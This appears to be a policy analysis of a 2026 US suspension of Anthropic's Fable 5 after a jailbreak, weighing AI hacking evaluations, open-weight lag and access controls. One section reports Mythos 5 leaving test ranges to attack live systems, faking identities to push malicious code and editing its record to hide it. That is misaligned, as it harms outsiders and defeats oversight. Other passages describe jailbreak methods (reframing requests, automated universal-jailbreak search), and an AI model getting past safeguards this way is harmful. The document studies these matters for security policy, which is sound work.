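Anthropic describes these promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of them are concessions won by the order. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Amodei and the officials had argued about the first of these, marginal uplift, on June 12 without an agreed way to measure it.

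Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The licence requirement had ended, but on June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, would regain access.

### Two accounts of June 12

Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's former AI and crypto "czar", published his account on June 13. Anthropic had given its own the night before, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) compares the two. Unnamed people on both sides added details in Axios and in an updated version of Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

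| | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the launch** | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. | The government explicitly approved the release. |
| **The demand** | Officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. | Officials set a 90-minute deadline to take the models down. They did not ask the company to work with them. |
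| **The reply** | Amodei refused. | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue. |
| **The evidence** | A highly credible partner of both sides found the jailbreak. | The government gave only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. |
| **The danger** | A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. | The bypass revealed only what other public models can already do. |
| **Earlier disputes** | They had nothing to do with the order. | The order was a "misunderstanding" and disproportionate. |

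Both sides accept that someone had found a real way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, that officials wanted the model offline that afternoon, and that Amodei did not agree to take it down. Both also said they wanted Fable 5 back in general use.

Both sides' accounts of the calls are less direct than they look. Sacks said his came from conversations with people inside and outside government, and introduced it with the words "here is what I believe to be true". Cai and Haslett do not name him among those on the calls. Anthropic's two signed statements omit the calls and the deadline, so that part of its case depends on unnamed sources.

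The administration's own accounts differ on the central charge that Amodei refused. The senior White House official who spoke to Politico said that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Someone who wanted the model down at once could call that a refusal, while Amodei could have thought the discussion was still open. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. If the deadline was 90 minutes, withdrawal was probably the only option Anthropic could have carried out in time, since it announced its improved classifier 18 days later.

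The disagreement about the deadline may be smaller than the quotations suggest. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, enough time for both a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of argument after it expired. An official's statement to Axios that the talks took place "early Friday" is harder to reconcile with this timing, because the person close to Anthropic says the first request for Amodei came around noon.

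Accounts from Anthropic's side also differ on whether the government approved the launch beforehand. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval, but a person close to the company told Politico that the government "didn't object" in several conversations. Under a voluntary system, a company could easily take a lack of objection as consent. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour the June 2 executive order.

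Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but said in the same statement that it had also reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order, along with a demonstration of the technique. That night, it described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public knowledge.

In a statement on June 30, Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's report had led to the order. It disclosed that the model had also written the exploit demonstration, which the company had not mentioned in its first statement. Anthropic now called the behaviour a "borderline case" for its safeguards, but maintained that it was routine defensive work and that weaker models could reproduce all of it. The statement did not address what Amodei had told Bessent and Cairncross on the phone.

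## How much harm could a model that finds software vulnerabilities do?

On June 12 Amodei and the officials were arguing about one way around Fable 5's safeguards. How much that workaround mattered depends on what the model can do without the safeguards and how much damage people could cause with that ability. These are the first two premises of the security case. Testers have established the first for several models. The second is harder to judge because damage depends not only on the skill that tests measure, but also on who uses it and how well the victims protect themselves.

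### From a flaw in code to a loss

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. It does no harm until an attacker completes several more steps. Suppose a company's staff log in from home through a program that skips the password check when a request arrives in an unusual format.

The attacker first has to find the mistake, by reading the program's code or sending it odd requests. The attacker then writes an exploit, here a short script that sends the right request and logs the attacker in. That login may belong to an ordinary employee with few rights, so the attacker chains a second exploit to the first, perhaps one that turns any user of the operating system into an administrator. Up to this point the attacker can work on a test machine at home. Getting in means running the chain against the company's real server, although many attackers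 skip the first three steps and use a stolen password. To stay in, the attacker adds hidden accounts or programs that survive a restart or a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw), and takes over other machines on the network. Finally, the attacker causes a loss by copying customer records, encrypting files for ransom or shutting down equipment.

AI models have now done work at each of these steps, in tests or in real attacks. In the real cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people still chose the victims and reviewed the stolen data. Amazon's technique in June got Fable 5 to take the first step several times and the second once. Sacks's word "cyberweapon" better fits a model that can also take the later steps.

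### Ten thousand flaws

Project Glasswing produced most of the evidence on the first step. On May 22, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview, the model announced in April, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

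Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000 yet, because the firms withhold details until users have had time to install the fixes. Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own search through more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the model would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

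In one case, Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a genuine website, so a customer visiting a fake bank page would have seen nothing wrong. The flaw has since been patched.

Anthropic sells the model and gains when it looks powerful, so the severity ratings deserve some caution. The Firefox figure is better evidence because Mozilla's engineers had to accept that each flaw was real before changing the browser.

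### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can link the steps together. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent works on its own towards a goal such as taking over every machine. The Last Ones imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that run industrial machinery.

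In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later put GPT-5.5's score at three in ten in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The third range, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest so far, and AISI covers it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

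| Simulation | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
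| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in, so the two Astra models had to find routes the testers had not intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A set-up error had given it a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

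AISI also tracks how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are newer than Mythos Preview, so with their safeguards off they would probably score at least as high.

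That is enough to support the first premise, but the scores are much weaker evidence for the second. The expected damage is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the average loss from a successful attack. A simulation measures only the chance of success, and under conditions that favour the attacker. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would get through good defences. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the 12 successes do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

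However, AISI limited how much text each model could process per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A patient attacker with more money might get further with it than AISI did.

A model may also pass a test by cheating rather than by using the skill AISI meant to test. AISI found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported. A shortcut would still be useful to a real attacker if it worked outside the test.

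The price of a run may matter more than the success rate, because it affects how many attacks people attempt. At $50 a run, a criminal could try 1,000 networks for $50,000 and profit if a single victim paid more than that in ransom.

### Attacks that investigators have traced to AI

Observed harm is better evidence for the second premise than any score. In the best-known early case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

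Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the attackers got past Claude's training by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it worked for a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then mapped the victims' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as stolen secrets, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

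The 80–90% is a share of the labour, so we can't infer from it how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI. A group able to build such a system could probably have managed some of them by hand, but more slowly.

Attackers went further in 2026. Anthropic's threat report of that September covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- A Russian-speaking spy, whose methods match those of the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The spy stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. When security software detected the spy's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it passed unnoticed.
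- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. After breaking into another software company, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. They had Claude search security and network products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one such search turned up more than a dozen possible ones in a month.
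- A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it.

Google found another case in May 2026, in which a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. Google thought it unlikely that the group had used Mythos, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that Google's discovery may have prevented mass exploitation.

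People are already doing serious harm with AI, and some of it, such as spying on Ukraine's armed forces, is a security matter by any definition. But these cases give the June order only limited direct support, because the skill at issue, finding vulnerabilities, accounts for only part of the harm. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen credentials, not newly discovered flaws. Anthropic itself argues that AI adds more risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by producing exploits in bulk.

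None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos either. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, but Mythos was also open only to selected organisations, and the public had Fable 5 for little more than two months of the period the report covers. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude and catches only some of the misuse, so the reported cases are a minimum. The report does not give total losses or estimate what the same criminals would have stolen without AI, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts.

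The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 are the best guide to how much damage a rare exploit can do when it spreads. In May, WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England using an exploit stolen, according to Microsoft, from the NSA. NotPetya used the same exploit a month later, and a White House assessment put its cost at more than $10 billion. Less skilled attackers had obtained the work of some of the most skilled, and officials fear a model could make this routine. None of the known AI cases has done damage on that scale.

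### Attacks that nobody ordered

Mythos 5 has also attacked real people and companies without being told to. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of these runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

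In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result of the attempt.

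AISI had created some of the conditions for this by giving the agents internet access, switching off the developers' safety classifiers, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 attacked real systems during one of Anthropic's own tests. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic found that fifteen systems installed the package and that Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the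 attack. The same summer, OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and accounts on four other services, according to TechSpot.

These incidents strengthen the first premise, because the model deceived people and entered systems outside any simulation. They can't explain the June 12 order, since Anthropic and AISI disclosed them only afterwards. A rule about foreigners would also do little to reduce this danger, because Mythos 5 behaved this way in an American company's tests as well as a British institute's.

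### Do such models help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders have some advantages in finding flaws. A software company has its source code, which attackers often lack, and can search a program for flaws before releasing it. One patch then protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually make important code much harder to attack, and some firms are already patching faster. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

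Until then, the trouble is that models find flaws faster than people can repair them. By May 22 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the code, and they had patched 75, or 14%. The share is low partly because many of the reports were recent and the usual deadline is 90 days. Anthropic had probably also missed some patches that maintainers didn't announce. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a broader count of 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 fixed.

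Companies that repair their own code patch vulnerabilities faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. The shortage is therefore worst in open-source software, where a few volunteers may maintain code that thousands of companies depend on.

A patch protects only the users who install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then attack users who have not updated. The faster a model can write the exploit, the less time users have to install the patch. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch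 within hours.

Some systems will never get a patch. A hospital scanner or factory controller can stay in use for decades, long after its maker stops issuing updates, and its owner may be unable to replace it. Owners can disconnect these machines or restrict network access to them, but a flaw that a model finds remains usable for as long as the machine runs. For these systems, a model that is better at finding flaws helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders mostly learn about flaws they can't patch.

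Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start on repairs, which is also the best argument for restricting access temporarily. The benefit depends on how much defenders can fix before the head start ends. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks, and AISI has since measured a narrower gap, so the head start may be short. With 14% of the reported flaws patched, a short head start would leave most of them open, although defenders would know where they were. A restriction that also takes the model away from the people making the repairs wastes the head start.

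In May, Anthropic saw the danger much as officials did in June. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models like Mythos and "potentially causing severe harm". It promised a general release once it had developed far stronger safeguards. Fable 5 came out 18 days later, and Amazon's researchers got past its new safeguards within the week. Officials who had taken the May warning seriously had reason to worry about any bypass, even one that turned out to be narrow.

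## How much danger does restricting one model remove?

Restricting a model removes only the danger that attackers could not pose by other means. Suppose a criminal group needs ten days to break into a company with Fable 5 and twelve days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale in June. Taking Fable 5 away would delay the group by two days. If GPT-5.5 could not do the job and the group had no skilled hackers, losing Fable 5 would prevent the attack.

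In each case, the group loses the model's marginal uplift, and the third premise of the security case rests on that uplift. It varies with the user as well as the model, because an intelligence agency with its own hackers may gain only speed where a beginner gains a new ability. It also shrinks as the alternatives improve, so testing one model alone can't measure it.

### "Fix this code"

The fullest public description of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked her to examine the research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the research paper.

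By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. The researchers then took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

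An attacker could use a repair to find the flaw it fixes, just as with a published patch. A script that tests the repair may also have to attempt the attack it should stop, so a defender's test can also work as an attacker's exploit. The classifier has access to the request and the code, but not to the user's intent.

Moussouris denies that any safeguard failed, arguing that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that officials had misread the paper. Anthropic's rules only partly support her. The guide to Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic published after the model's return, treats fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that the classifiers are supposed to block. By these standards, most of what Amazon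 obtained was harmless, but the one exploit demonstration is harder to classify.

### What the retests can and can't establish

Anthropic reported on June 30 that when it gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration was even easier, and all eight models that Anthropic lists reproduced it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

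Kimi K2.7 is the most telling of these because its weights are beyond the US government's reach, whereas the government could have restricted Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by letter too. In an open letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of security practitioners wrote that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others they use daily.

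Anthropic has an interest in the result, though anyone with the paper can repeat the tests. The bigger weakness is that the tasks were easy, and tasks that every model can do don't show which model is most capable. The catalogued flaws may also have appeared in the models' training data. This doesn't apply to the planted flaws, but Anthropic called the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed "relatively simple". The retests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker almost nothing new. They are much weaker evidence about what the same prompt would get from Fable 5 if the code contained a flaw that only a Mythos-level model could find.

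On that second point, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, praised Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic says the praise covered even the old ones that Amazon had got past. That is hard to reconcile with the alarm in the same department's letter. But Anthropic reported CAISI's judgment only on June 30, and Lutnick may not have had it when he signed the order.

### The bear outside its cage

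The government's best reply is that getting past the safeguards was worrying even though the flaws were trivial. The blogger thezvi thought the order absurd but put this reply well in *The Once And Future Fable #3*: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying thing is that it got out. Fable 5 had the same model as Mythos 5 behind its classifiers. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced them that more serious jailbreaks were imminent.

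AISI had produced better evidence for this worry than Amazon did. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a method that AISI developed in February. Attackers who lack a model's weights usually see only that it refuses, which doesn't tell them how close they came. AISI's testers start with a large batch of harmful prompts, add random distortions until some get through, and use the share that gets through as a score. They then search for extra text that raises the score while they gradually remove the distortions. The resulting text makes the model answer the undistorted harmful prompts, and often others as well.

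In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, AISI jailbroke that model for single exchanges within hours. Within days, it had extended the jailbreak to conversations in which the model works as an agent over many steps, as a real attack would require. Anthropic maintained on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but thought someone probably would eventually.

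So officials had good reason to doubt that the barrier would hold, but the same reasoning applies to GPT-5.5. AISI had already got past that model's safeguards, and in its tests GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network about as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch, AISI believes the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI may have closed the route that AISI found. Still, a foreign team skilled enough to jailbreak Fable 5 could probably jailbreak GPT-5.5 too, so on June 12 it lost only the extra capability that a jailbroken Fable 5 has over a jailbroken GPT-5.5.

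thezvi also proposed an experiment to settle whether the bear was really out. Take valuable, unpatched code from the real world in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Give it to people who do not know where the flaw is or what kind it is. Let some of them attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable group succeeds more often, the technique provides uplift.

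The experiment would need many pieces of code, since one success could be luck, and a secure place to run, since the flaws would be live. Finding no uplift would clear Amazon's technique, but the next technique might still work. To measure that risk, testers would have to record how many hours skilled teams need to find any bypass that passes the same experiment, then do the same for rival models and compare. Anthropic's published retests did not go this far, because they reused the targets in Amazon's report.

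### How serious was this jailbreak?

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners have drafted since the dispute runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level. Applied to Amazon's finding, the criteria give roughly these grades:

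| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe. | Zero, if Anthropic's retests are right. |
| **Breadth** | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack. | Fairly low. It worked on several flaws, but only to find them and, once, to demonstrate one. |
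| **Ease of weaponization** | Someone who knows the technique can mount an attack with little effort or skill in prompting. | Middling. The prompt is trivial, but the researchers did several steps by hand. |
| **Discoverability** | The technique is public or very easy to find. | High. It consists of three ordinary words, which newspapers have printed. |

"Capability gain" in the draft means marginal uplift. A jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy the technique is to find or use. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding should be rated CJS-0.

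The draft measures the gain against the tools that exist on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic proposed the veto while defending itself against a finding that the veto dismisses. This gives others reason to check the rule, although measuring uplift is sound in itself and Amazon, which made the finding, is helping to draft the scale. A more substantial complaint is that none of the four criteria covers evidence that a barrier is weak, which a jailbreak can still provide when it yields nothing useful. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a level, but never lower it, if they think the score understates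 the real risk. One reason it gives for raising a level is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris's main argument, that nobody can remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defence, comes close to meeting that condition. However, Anthropic did block the technique within weeks, though this caused more false alarms.

CNAS proposed its own scale, which rates jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the released content is and whether people could already get it. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long stretch of autonomous work. On depth, AISI's progress against Fable 5 looks more worrying than Amazon's three words.

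### A worked example

Marginal uplift can be turned into a rough number of attacks prevented:

**Attacks averted = groups × share actually blocked × difference in monthly success rate × months until a substitute appears**

The figures in this example are invented. Fifty hostile groups want to use a model, and a restriction cuts off 20 of them. With the model, each group has a 10% chance of carrying out a successful attack in any month. An equally good model will be freely available in four months. How much danger the restriction removes depends on what the 20 groups can do with the best alternative until then.

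| Monthly success rate with the alternative | Difference | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 50 × 0.4 × 0.02 × 4 = 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 50 × 0.4 × 0.08 × 4 = 6.4 |

If the restriction costs $200 million, it is not worth the cost in the first row, however much damage the average attack would have done. In the second row, it is worth the cost only if the average attack would have done more than $125 million in damage, and in the third row only if it would have done more than about $31 million.

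The same calculation can account for jailbreaks. As long as Fable 5's classifiers work, they pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so the model gives an attacker little that other models don't. Suppose a group without a serious jailbreak has a success rate of 0.02 whichever model it uses, and a group with one raises its rate to 0.10 by using Fable 5. If each group has a one-in-four chance of having such a jailbreak, the average gain is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02, and the restriction averts 1.6 attacks. Officials and Anthropic could agree on everything else here and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely a group is to have such a jailbreak.

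The formula counts all attacks equally, whether they steal a customer list or black out a country. It also assumes the difference stays constant until the substitute arrives, but alternatives usually improve gradually. If the difference shrinks steadily to zero over the four months, the totals halve to 0.8 and 3.2. But a restriction might delay the substitute, which would raise the totals. Some developers may be catching up by distillation, and cutting off their access could slow them down.

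### How long until a substitute appears?

The most dependable substitute for attackers is an open-weight model, because no provider can monitor the attackers or close their accounts. The strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek. Their lag behind closed models is usually measured as the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model to match it.

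Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depend on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It also has a separate index for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses. CAISI runs its own mix of tests, two of which use questions that developers can't have seen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compare models on hacking alone, using short tasks and AISI's simulated networks.

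| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
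| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because some use public tests and others use private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. The estimates for hacking agree more closely, at roughly half a year.

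The difference in ability was still wide in June, when GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones. The next month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the newer Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. They also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The top models wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

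Then the gap for that generation of models closed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company held back the weights for only two weeks of safety testing. By late October, the model had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 worked from the repair to the flaw and from the flaw to an attack, which is the dangerous version of what Amazon's researchers did in June, and this required no jailbreak of an American model.

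Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi took over the whole of the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences mean little with so few attempts. More importantly, Kimi refused nothing, and each success cost about $42.

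No defenders were watching these networks. Neither model could take over AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, but OpenAI's newest closed models have. Closed models therefore regain their lead with each new generation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

These dates provide real values for the formula's last term and some idea of the third. For groups that could use only open-weight models, withholding Mythos-level ability from June could have delayed their access to it by about five months, and the difference in success rates was probably large at first. For groups able to jailbreak GPT-5.5, the difference was probably small from the start. But the order lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. Using the invented figures, it would have averted just under 1 attack instead of 6.4, or about 0.24 instead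 of 1.6, not counting any lasting benefit from the safeguards that Anthropic improved in the meantime.

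## Can a hosted model be kept from foreign adversaries?

The June order kept hostile foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days by cutting off nearly everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations called it "tantamount to a blanket ban" in practice. A government can't rely on that method for long if it wants its own companies to use the models. The fourth premise of the security case is that the restriction would keep the model from adversaries. A better test of that premise is the rule as Lutnick wrote it, under which Americans keep access and foreigners lose it.

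A narrower ban gives some idea of how that rule would have worked. Anthropic's terms already barred people in China from using its models, but many used them anyway.

### Ways round a ban

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the grey market that serves Chinese users, drawing on research by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Suppliers open accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for verification codes and accept Chinese forms of payment. Many customers connect through a "transfer station", a relay that forwards their requests and hides where they came from. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

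Despite the ban, Chinese users pay resellers as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people and sell records of their customers' conversations. Some resellers also charge for a leading model and secretly send the request to a cheaper one. These practices would give a spy reason to avoid resellers, but a student or a petty criminal might not care.

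Other users steal access. In one case from Anthropic's September threat report, an attacker stole an API key, the password that lets a program use the model, and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. Checking the account holder's passport would not have helped, because the key belonged to a genuine customer.

A hostile state can also work through people who would pass any check. It could set up a company in the United States and hire citizens to use the model on its behalf. An approved partner might also share its access by giving a foreign subsidiary a login or running requests for a client.

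### What an identity check can establish

An identity check compares a document with official records or with the face of the person presenting it. At best, it establishes who opened the account and, if the document records it, that person's citizenship. It can't establish who will use the account the next day, who is paying them or what they want.

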